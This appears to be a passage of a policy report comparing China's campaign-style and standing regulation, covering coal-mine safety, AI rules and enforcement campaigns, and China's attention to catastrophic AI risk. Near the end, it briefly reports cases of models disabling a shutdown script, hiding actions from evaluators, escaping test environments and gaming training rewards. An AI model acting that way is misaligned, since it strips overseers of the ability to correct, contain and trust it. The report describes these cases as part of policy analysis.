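The death rate for 2025 comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Multiplying that rate by 4.83 billion tons, the output reported in *China’s coal output hits record in 2025 even as it burns less*, gives the estimate of 220 deaths. The 2023 estimate uses the same method.

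### Closures, machines and demand

China Labour Bulletin's *Deaths from coal mine accidents in China fall to new low* (2019) argues that mine closures and weak demand for coal did far more to reduce deaths than the government's safety measures. Inspectors ordered 6,210 mines to stop production in 2018 and imposed 1.33 billion yuan in fines, but the Hong Kong labor rights group thought owners treated such penalties as a cost of doing business.

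The fines were small, averaging about 0.36 yuan per ton of the year's output, when a ton sold for several hundred yuan. Stopping production costs an owner much more. A mine that sells a million tons a year at 600 yuan a ton loses about 1.6 million yuan in revenue for every day it is shut.

Tim Wright, a historian of the Chinese coal industry, argues instead that the state's commitment was central to the speed of the improvement, which was unusual. US coal-mine deaths fell 91% in 55 years, from 3,242 in 1907, the worst year, to 289 in 1962, according to *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, published by the US mine safety regulator, MSHA. Deaths in China fell 95% in the 16 years to 2018. China benefited from starting late because it could buy gas monitors and cutting machines that other countries had spent decades developing. But this equipment could help only if mine owners bought it,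 and many had preferred not to.

Weak demand can't explain most of the decline. Between 2002 and 2012 China's coal output more than doubled, yet deaths fell by 80%.

Mine closures explain more of the improvement in safety. In the early 2000s, small township and village mines produced about a third of the country's coal but had around two-thirds of the deaths. The government closed thousands of them, often in campaigns, and the number of coal mines fell from about 25,000 in 2005 to under 5,000 in 2020. Small mines are easy to reopen once inspectors leave, so closures probably lasted best where a larger company took over the coal and had its own reasons to stop others from mining it. Shanxi, the leading coal province, used such takeovers to cut its mines from about 2,600 to about 1,050 between 2008 and 2010.

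China Labour Bulletin and Wright therefore disagree partly about what counts as a safety measure, because the government itself closed many of these mines.

Closures still leave a large part of the improvement unexplained. The big state-owned mines, which were the safest, had roughly one death per million tons in the early 2000s. At that rate, mining all of China's coal in 2025 would have killed about 4,800 people instead of 220. The mines that stayed open must also have become much safer.

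Machines account for some of the drop in deaths per ton. Suppose a mine has 1,000 workers underground and averages one death a year. If it buys cutting machines and needs only 200 workers for the same output, it will average one death every five years, even if each remaining miner faces the same danger as before. Mechanization therefore lowers deaths per ton faster than it lowers the risk to any one miner.

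Demand may have mattered more after 2020. China Labour Bulletin had warned that if demand recovered, owners would increase production without proper precautions. When power shortages hit much of China in the autumn of 2021, the government pressed mines to dig more coal. The death rate more than doubled by 2023. According to Mining Magazine's *12 dead as China establishes new coal safety law*, the surge in deaths led the government to introduce a new safety law, which took effect in 2024. By 2025 the rate had fallen almost to its 2021 level, despite record output. So rising demand can undo some progress for a few years, but higher output doesn't have to mean more deaths.

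### Inspectors who answer to Beijing

In 2000 the government set up a separate safety agency for coal mines, now called the National Mine Safety Administration. Its provincial offices answer to Beijing, so a county leader who depends on a mine for taxes has less power over them than over the county's own inspectors. The agency gives Beijing direct oversight all year, whereas the central environmental inspections gave it similar oversight for about a month at a time.

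Local governments supervise mines as well, and a case in Guizhou province shows the difference. CCTV's *蒙蔽瓦斯探头 编造虚假报告* (2026) ("Blinding Gas Sensors, Fabricating Reports") reports that on the night of May 9, 2026, officials in the agency's Guizhou office saw on their remote monitoring system that methane had reached 1.75% in one part of the Yangjiazhai mine, where the limit is 1%. Only one of the four sensors there had raised the alarm. Staff had moved the other three on the orders of the manager on duty, putting one in front of a compressed-air pipe so that it measured fresh air. They then disconnected the sensor that had raised the alarm.

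Two inspectors from the local district's energy bureau were responsible for checking the mine's sensor readings and cameras every day. They didn't notice that the methane reading had dropped straight to zero instead of declining gradually, or that a lift for miners had been running for more than two months without its annual safety test.

The mine closed for five days and paid a fine of 1.65 million yuan, and two employees went to prison for six and seven months. An agency official said the motive was money, since an alarm would have meant evacuating the mine and losing production. The agency's power to halt production is its best deterrent, but it also gives mines a reason to hide gas.

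Remote monitoring now covers every coal mine in normal operation, according to GMT8 Press' *The number of mining accidents and the number of casualties* (2025). This monitoring depends on working equipment. CCTV also reports that between 2021 and 2023 an unlicensed company in the same city, Liupanshui, issued more than 10,000 fake test reports for gas detectors and other instruments. Its customers included 37 of the city's 101 working mines. Inspectors discovered the fraud after finding a broken detector with a fresh test label.

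### The death ceilings

In February 2004 the national work-safety regulator also gave each province a limit on accidental deaths for the year, with separate limits for coal mining, roads, fires and other categories. Officials in a province that exceeded these "death ceilings" would find it harder to be promoted. The regulator published the provinces' figures in the People's Daily. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) reports that deaths across all categories fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

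Fisman and Wang then tested whether deaths were reported honestly. No province can control its accidents exactly, so its deaths should end up just above the ceiling about as often as just below it. They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling and looked for a sudden change in the number of cases at 1.

In every category, far fewer cases fell just above the ceiling than just below it. The nine-month figures showed no such drop at three-quarters of the ceiling, except in coal mining. Most of the manipulation therefore seems to have happened in the last quarter, when officials could see how many deaths they needed to leave out.

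Officials had several ways to do this. A road accident victim who survived more than seven days did not count as a road death, so officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive that long. In 2007 the regulator issued a note explaining that deaths at unlicensed firms counted too, which suggests that some local governments had left them out. The break at the ceiling was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

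By 2015, 20 provinces had also adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which tied the careers of city and county officials to local ceilings. Among provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19%. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives for local officials helped reduce deaths. But the result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it is weaker still when they measure how far deaths were below or above the ceiling. The rules may also have given city and provincial officials a shared reason to hide deaths, much as higher stakes increased collusion in Zhou's study of local governments.

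The ceilings may still have saved lives. Regulators based each year's ceiling largely on the deaths a province had reported the year before, so hiding deaths became harder over time. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 100 has 105 deaths but reports 99. If its next ceiling is 97, it will have to hide eight deaths to stay within it, unless its mines and roads become safer. Fisman and Wang could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real.

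Most of the decline in reported coal deaths was probably real. On average, provinces reported coal deaths 18% below their ceilings, so underreporting by just enough to meet the target can explain only a small part of the long decline. Large disasters, which are harder to conceal, also became much rarer. Local officials might hide one death from a roof fall, but they would struggle to hide dozens from the families, other miners and the press. Between October 2004 and November 2005, four explosions each killed more than 140 miners. By January 2019, China had gone 25 months without a coal-mine accident that killed more than 30 people.

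### Bribes and safety equipment

A mine owner who bribes the right official doesn't need to hide anything. In 2005 the government ordered officials to give up their investments in coal mines, because an official who owns part of a mine has little reason to close it.

Xi's anti-corruption campaign offered a way to measure how much ties between mines and local officials harmed safety. *Anti-corruption, safety compliance and coal mine deaths* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared provinces from 2004 to 2017 and found that coal-mine death rates fell significantly more where the campaign was stronger. Mines also committed fewer safety violations and invested more in fixed assets, while their costs rose and their profits fell. Xu and colleagues conclude that the campaign made it harder for mines and local officials to collude, and they rule out more frequent inspections as the explanation.

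The slump in coal demand in the mid-2010s could also have reduced profits, but it would hardly have persuaded mines to invest more. Their explanation is therefore fairly convincing, since spending rose and violations fell. If the campaign ends, mines will probably keep the equipment they bought.

Deaths had already fallen by 80% before the campaign began, so the campaign may have helped continue the improvement but can't have started it.

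### After the Liushenyu explosion

On May 22, 2026, gas exploded in the Liushenyu mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi. The explosion killed 82 people and injured 128, and two more were still missing in June. The nine major accidents across all industries in 2025 killed a total of 129 people, according to *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026).

Officials had known the mine was dangerous. The national agency had put it on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026). *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account after fatal* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the county's party secretary, Zhao Yongjin, had inspected it only a few months before the explosion. The Beijing News reporter Wang (2026) found in *82人遇难2人失联* ("82 Dead, 2 Missing") that twice as many people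 were underground as the mine had publicly declared.

The discipline authorities began investigating Zhao in June. In July they announced an investigation of Hu Haijun, the head of the national agency's Shanxi office, and by July 19 they were investigating six people from that office (Wu 2026, *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查*, "Six From the Shanxi Mine Safety Bureau Under Investigation"). The authorities gave no details of Hu's alleged offenses. If the offenses involved the mines he supervised, answering to Beijing did not protect his office from the kind of collusion that local inspectors are prone to.

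The government responded much as it did before it had a permanent agency, by ordering a blanket inspection. Safety checks tightened the coal supply. National output in June was 9.7% lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026).

A new campaign followed in early July, covering mines, chemical plants, fire safety and other areas. China Daily's *Campaign launched to crack down on illegal workplace safety practices* (2026) reports that six central bodies jointly launched it, including the supreme court, the supreme procuratorate and the public security authorities. The campaign focuses on missing permits, falsified safety records and deliberate violations such as forcing workers to take unnecessary risks. In coal mining, its targets include unlicensed operations and working areas that companies hide from inspectors.

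All of this was already illegal, and inspectors were already responsible for finding it. The campaign mainly adds heavier penalties and closer cooperation with police, prosecutors and courts. This could be useful if it lasts, because officials in Guizhou also want more safety cases to end in criminal prosecution. But a mine that can hide a working area from its regular inspectors may be able to keep it hidden for a few more months, until the campaign ends.

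Routine enforcement, which did not depend on a national campaign, continued at the same time. In September investigators published their report on a flood that had killed five people at the Datonggou mine in Heilongjiang the previous December. Sun (2026) writes in *黑龙江鸡西大通沟煤矿“12·21”较大水害事故调查报告发布* ("Report Released on the Datonggou Mine Flood") that the investigators recommended prosecuting three managers and disciplining 27 other people, including staff of the district government and the city's coal bureau.

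The national safety regulator's guidelines for state-run coal mines also require mines to give every worker the authority to order an evacuation when there are signs of danger, according to Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety*. China Labour Bulletin had long wanted workers' representatives to have the power to stop production. Miners are often the first to notice a hazard and, unlike visiting inspectors, are there on every shift. But a miner who stops production on a false alarm will need protection from an angry manager, and China has no independent unions to provide it.

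### Why attention to the mines lasted

Campaigns helped to close small mines, but the mines that stayed open became safer over two decades of investment and year-round supervision. Frequent deaths also kept reminding leaders of the problem. No official could claim for long that it had gone away when 19 miners were dying every day, and even at the 2025 rate, about four died every week.

Deaths are also easier to count than most harms that campaigns address. The manipulation at the ceilings was serious, but Beijing could still compare deaths across provinces and years. When deaths rose after 2021, leaders could see the increase and change the rules.

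It was also usually clear whom to punish. A coal mine stays in one place and has an owner, a manager and a license that the government can cancel. Investigators can trace a mine explosion to one company, and often to the person who moved the sensor, whereas smog over a city may come from thousands of chimneys and exhaust pipes. The permanent agency used these advantages because its staff had no other priority to return to when a campaign ended.

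These conditions suit common accidents better than rare disasters. China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* (2021) reports that nearly half of that year's recorded accidents involved mechanical failures or transport inside mines, and that most of these killed or injured few people. Annual totals mostly reflect accidents like these. In January 2026, four months before the Liushenyu explosion, Hu's office reported that coal-mine deaths in Shanxi had fallen by 71.4% since 2021 (GMT8 Press, *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased*, 2026).

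The improvement may have been real and still have been weak evidence about the risk of a large explosion. Suppose a province has a 10% chance of such a disaster each year. It then has a 66% chance of going four years without one. If the annual risk doubles to 20%, that chance is still 41%. To notice that the risk had doubled, inspectors would have to check gas levels, ventilation and the number of people underground, and mine operators have learned to falsify this information.

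## Has China governed AI by campaigns or by standing rules?

China has used both campaigns and standing rules. The standing rules determine which AI services a company may offer to the public and what it must check first, and the internet regulator administers them all year. On April 30 in both 2025 and 2026, the regulator also launched a national campaign against AI misuse, largely to enforce existing rules. Coal-mine regulation works similarly, but the AI rules are only a few years old, and officials have no measure as clear as deaths for judging whether the rules are working.

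The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping heads. The CAC's older job is controlling what people post online, and much of its AI work extends that job to AI-generated text and images.

### The platform crackdown and its reversal

The first of the AI rules came out of a crackdown on China's internet companies. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. The party's leaders then called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", and agencies that had mostly left the big platforms alone rushed to punish them.

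The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021. That July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

The leadership changed course in the spring of 2022, when the economy was weak and technology shares had collapsed. In March a committee under Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish "rectifying" the platforms soon, and in April the Politburo called for normalized supervision and for measures to support the industry. Some cases took longer to close. The CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan that July, and regulators fined Ant about 7 billion a year later. In February 2025 Ma attended a meeting at which Xi encouraged private entrepreneurs.

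The legal scholar Angela Zhang explains these swings in *High Wire* (2024). China's top leaders set the direction but rely on agencies to tell them what companies are doing, and the agencies rely on the leaders for approval. While the leaders favor growth, an agency gains little by confronting a successful company, so problems accumulate. Once the leaders show displeasure, no agency wants to look lenient, and enforcement goes too far. The leaders notice the damage late and reverse themselves. Zhang's account resembles Zhou's account of campaigns, except that the main targets are companies instead of local officials. The cause of this reversal is harder to identify, because lockdowns and a property slump also gave the leaders good reason to want growth in 2022.

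Some of the changes lasted. A law on personal data took effect in November 2021, and the legislature strengthened the antitrust law in 2022. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which four agencies issued at the height of the crackdown, took effect in March 2022 and created the filing system that China now uses for AI.

### The standing rules

China has built its AI rules one kind of service at a time.

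| In force from | Rule | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Companies file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", such as face-swapping | Providers verify users and mark content that could mislead people |
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion pass a security assessment and file with the CAC |
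| September 2025 | Labelling | AI-generated content carries visible or embedded labels |
| November 2025 | National safety standard | Developers test training data and answers |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The state supports AI development and strengthens safety supervision |
| July 2026 | Human-like AI services | Chatbots and companions that imitate a personality meet additional requirements |

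The filing system has three parts, according to the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* ("Guide to Algorithm Filing, Model Filing and Registration"). A company files a recommendation algorithm, with its own safety assessment, within ten working days of starting the service. For a large AI model, it applies to the provincial CAC office, which passes the application to Beijing. The CAC publishes a list of the models it accepts. A company that only connects its product to a listed model goes through a simpler registration.

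A model must be on the list before the public can use it, so filing works much like a licence. But the 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing it.

In February 2024, regulators introduced a version of the technical standards that requires developers to test a model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and it must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90% threshold, which may be tolerable for insults but would not be for instructions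 on making a weapon.

The final standard has much more detail on practices such as keeping personal information out of training data. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, doubts in a note to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

The amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI safety into national legislation. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no specific duty for developers, though the amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan.

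More rules followed in 2026. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that in April the CAC published the measures on human-like AI and draft rules that would require consent to use a person's likeness in a "digital human". There were also trial measures on the ethical review of AI, which the Institute of Physics in Beijing reprinted in a staff newsletter that spring.

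### Who enforces the rules between campaigns?

The CAC and its local offices do most of this work, and they process model filings whether or not a campaign is under way. The Next Web reported that 346 generative AI services had completed filing by March 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (January 2026) reported that the capital had more than 200 filed models, or 30% of the national total. That implies about 670 nationwide, nearly double the March 2025 figure. Shanghai's science and technology commission counts another 137 in Shanghai, so the offices of two cities have handled about half of the country's filed models.

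These figures show that the registry is growing, but not how carefully officials examine each model. Local offices do sometimes act on what they find. The privacy association IAPP reports that in Shanghai, the CAC found that several generative AI platforms had skipped mandatory security assessments and had produced pornography and violent content. The CAC made some of them suspend service until it had reviewed their corrections.

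Other agencies enforce their own rules. The broadcasting regulator supervises online video. In the spring of 2025 the National Cybersecurity Information Center found 35 apps, including the well-known chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, collecting more personal data than they were entitled to, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, Cited for Illegal* (2025).

Platforms do much of the checking for regulators, especially for labels, since only they can examine millions of posts a day. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items over unlabelled AI content (TechNode 2026). The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts for this by early May. TechNode also describes the February penalties as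 part of a campaign, so routine enforcement and campaigns are not clearly separate here.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC has announced a list of Qinglang ("Clear and Bright") campaigns every year since 2021. *China targets AI misuse in 2025 cyberspace cleanup initiative* (Guo, 2025) reports that AI misuse became a central focus of the list in February 2025. The campaign began on April 30 and was to last three months.

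Wininger (2025), in *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”*, translates the campaign's list of targets. The first phase dealt mainly with the companies supplying AI. Officials looked for models that had not been filed, apps that "undress" people in photographs, voice cloning without consent, unlawful training data, missing labels, weak security checks, and products that gave unsafe medical or financial advice. The second phase dealt with uses of AI such as spreading rumors, impersonating celebrities, making pornography and running large numbers of fake accounts.

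By June 20 the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Most of this seems to have happened in Shanghai, where the regulator had reported removing more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents about a week earlier (TechNode 2025). That would be 85% of the items and 77% of the products. Shanghai is home to large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, but Beijing and Guangdong have larger ones, so either most other places did very little in the first seven weeks or they counted differently.

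The 2026 campaign was longer, at four months. It again checked filing and safety review, which had been targets the year before. The new targets are in the CAC's notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*. One was "data poisoning", which means planting false material where AI models will learn from it or look it up. A company might fill the web with fake reviews so that chatbots recommend its product. The notice also covered cyberattacks using AI, AI agents that steal data or account keys, and open-source sites that fail to deal with high-risk models and datasets.

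The second phase added muddled, low-grade AI content, or "digital swill" in the translation used by Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). It also covered videos that use AI to rewrite classic novels and films.

Xinhuanet's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* ("First Phase of the Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications") (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces of unlawful* (2026) give the results of the campaign's two phases.

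| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalized | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |

In the first phase of 2026, officials dealt with four times as many products as in the first phase of 2025 and removed six times as many items. The 2026 phase was somewhat longer, but not nearly enough to explain the increase. Officials may have worked harder or searched for more kinds of violation, and far more people were using AI. As with the number of officials punished for corruption, a rising total could reflect better enforcement, a worsening problem, or both.

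The changes companies made are more informative. According to Xinhuanet, Huawei added a check for filing and labelling to its app store, which should now block unfiled services before anyone can download them. The developer MiniMax blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, while DeepSeek built a tool for detecting manipulated samples into its data processing. The companies and the regulator both have reason to exaggerate these improvements. But an app-store check takes little effort to keep running, so it is more likely to last than a mass deletion of posts.

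### One problem, several campaigns

Smaller campaigns fill much of the time between the national ones, and they often overlap. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator began a campaign against AI-altered versions of classic films and television shows. In February the CAC targeted the same kind of video in its month-long Spring Festival campaign, along with holiday rumors and posts that encourage "marriage fears" (Jiang 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation ahead of Spring*). The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) ("Over 49,000 Accounts Penalized in AI Clean-up") links to a report that the holiday campaign dealt with 39,000 accounts. The second phase of the national AI campaign then covered altered classics again.

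In July the authorities launched another four-month drive, against AI content that harms children, including "toxic animations" (OECD 2026, *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors*). The national campaign was already targeting such content.

The broadcasting regulator's drive is the clearest attempt to turn an AI campaign into routine. Li Zheng (2026), in *持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条* ("Nearly 9,400 Illegal Videos Removed in November"), reports that the work has continued under a permanent arrangement since February 1. In November some of the main platforms removed almost 9,400 videos and penalized more than 30 accounts. Checks were still going on ten months after the campaign, longer than the typical factory kept up its improvements after a pollution inspection. However, enough altered videos evidently remained online under the permanent arrangement for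 the CAC to target them again in the summer.

Labelling followed a different path, with the 2025 campaign beginning four months before the labelling measures took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results of Clear and Bright* records that, during the campaign, Shanghai tried out the requirements and several companies worked on embedded labels. The campaign therefore let companies practise complying before the measures applied. It did not produce full compliance, since missing labels were a target again in 2026, along with services that remove labels.

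### Are the AI campaigns now regularized?

Companies have good reason to expect another AI campaign in 2027. The CAC launched both campaigns on the same date, with the same two-part structure, and it plans its Qinglang actions as a yearly series. Its *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright* (2026), which covers a campaign against malicious rumors about businesses, cites the work arrangements for that year's series. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) ("China's Internet Regulator Takes Stock of Its AI Campaign"), citing Xinhua, also calls Qinglang an annual initiative.

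On this evidence, the AI actions are becoming a regularized campaign, though there have been only two rounds so far. Qinglang as a whole is firmly established, but the CAC chooses the campaign's subjects each year and could replace AI with something else. The environmental inspections now have their own regulations, so they would be harder to drop.

The AI campaigns also rely more on local offices than those inspections did. Instead of sending teams from Beijing to get around these offices, the CAC mostly gives extra orders to the ones that enforce the rules the rest of the year. This approach is better suited to a shortage of staff than to local disloyalty, and less has to change when the campaign ends. But if a city's office is reluctant to trouble an important local AI company, the campaign does little to overcome that reluctance.

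Repeating a campaign should work best on companies that have something to lose. A large developer that expects a check every spring may as well file its models and keep its filters running, but the maker of an "undressing" app can close it in May and release it under another name in September. The notices for both years listed "one-click undressing" apps and "shell" apps (thin copies of other services), so the first campaign did not get rid of them.

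### Mobilizing for adoption

The government is also mobilizing officials to spread AI. The "AI Plus" initiative first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2024. In August 2025, the State Council issued the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which promotes AI in almost every industry and part of society through 2035. The government wants the use of AI agents and new-generation smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

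AI Plus has a ten-year horizon, so it is not a campaign in the strict sense. It is closer to the New Socialist Countryside program. Local governments have written their own versions, including a Shanghai plan for "AI plus manufacturing". They can easily meet their target for show, because an office can announce that it has installed an AI model without finding much use for it.

This was happening before the State Council's document. After DeepSeek's models became famous in early 2025, government departments and state companies hurried to announce that they had installed one. The security company Qi An Xin (2025) complained that installing a model had become an important indicator of carrying out AI Plus. It found that 88.9% of the privately installed models it monitored were open to anyone on the internet without a password. Qi An Xin sells protection against such problems, so it has an interest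 in raising the alarm, but a missing password is easy to verify.

The CAC later warned government offices against adopting AI models indiscriminately. Its guide, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, encourages them to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, and urges lower levels of government to use the systems of the levels above them. This should reduce waste and leave fewer badly protected installations, although a flaw in one shared system would affect many offices at once.

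AI Plus also gives regulators a reason to go easy on the companies that supply the technology. Angela Zhang argues that China's AI rules have so far been lenient and have mainly signalled support for the industry. If the pattern of the platform crackdown repeats, this leniency could let problems build up until a serious accident brings an abrupt change.

The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 fit the lenient part of this account fairly well. In Xinhuanet's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) ("Second Phase of the Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications"), the CAC praises the companies behind the leading chatbots for tightening their controls. The offenders it lists are individual accounts and a few apps with partly hidden names. Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan faced public criticism over data collection in 2025, but regulators have not treated any leading AI developer as harshly as they treated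 Alibaba or Didi.

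## Would protection against catastrophic AI risk get steady investment or a campaign?

By late 2026, catastrophic AI risk had received modest but steady attention in China and no campaign of its own. Officials revise a national framework on AI risks every year, standards committees meet regularly, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is setting up a department whose work covers dangers such as biological weapons. But most of these efforts are voluntary, and the government publishes no budget for them.

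### Three things called AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for three different goals. The first is to control what AI models produce about politics and other sensitive subjects. The second is to prevent fraud, data leaks and other common misuse and accidents. Some officials also want to guard against catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The filing system and the Qinglang campaigns deal mostly with content and common misuse.

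China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks with China on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies." More effort on "AI safety" in China could therefore mean more censorship, and it could also mean better consumer protection. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led set of tests for problems such as data leaks and false answers. A model could do well on the tests for those two problems and still help someone design a pathogen.

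Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The skills that let an AI agent break into a shop's payment system might also let it shut down a power grid, so MiniMax's filter against requests for viruses and phishing software may help a little against both kinds of attack.

### What the government has set up

The main official document is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the CAC. TC260 published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, and released this one on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released").

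TC260 writes that AI is already speeding up its own development, as models learn to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether it advances faster than they can predict and control. The committee describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid their actions from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks, but in the same paragraph it calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

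Companies do not have to follow the framework. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again"), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the 2025 version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Emergency planning is at an early stage. A revised national emergency plan of early 2025 lists AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That April, the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018, and Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *AI Safety in China #20* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. TC260 published an emergency-response guide in September 2025, but it barely covers the risks of the most advanced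 models, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. A year later, the committee was still calling for the systems Xi had described.

China also has a body for discussing these risks with foreigners. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to a June report by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That July it hosted the first session on AI safety for the full audience of Shanghai's World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

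Leading Chinese institutions founded the association, whose Chinese name includes the term "research network". It has not published a budget or staff count of its own. The British institute began as a government taskforce with £100 million.

The current Five-Year Plan supports protection against catastrophic AI risk only in general terms. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists "ensuring both development and security" among the core principles and calls for officials to prepare better for "worst-case scenarios". This principle covers the whole economy and society, so it guarantees nothing for AI in particular. The party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan were more specific, calling for stronger AI governance through laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines.

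The work on standards is more concrete. In May 2026, more than 350 representatives of over 200 organizations met in Shanghai for a meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). It was the group's second full meeting of the year. Most attendees have other jobs, so the attendance doesn't show how many people work on AI safety full-time.

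### Companies, researchers and money

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models for safety, but they rarely publish the results of any safety tests they run. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety test result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by the day of release. The companies may have tested other models privately. The count also includes models from as early as 2021, when such tests were rare everywhere, so a count of only the most powerful recent models would be more informative.

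ByteDance made the clearest new commitment in October 2026. Its AI research unit, Seed, is the first leading AI laboratory in China to set up a department for safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend), according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Caixin reports that the department will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seed promised a "long-term investment" and began recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten is a small number for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but few other staff figures for this work in China are public.

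Other developers have taken smaller steps. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards. In December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

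Research has grown faster than any of this. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia AI's later counts as about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Output almost quadrupled in about two years, without a catastrophe to prompt it. Single months can be unusual, and AI research as a whole grew too, but this is some of the best evidence that the subject can hold researchers' attention.

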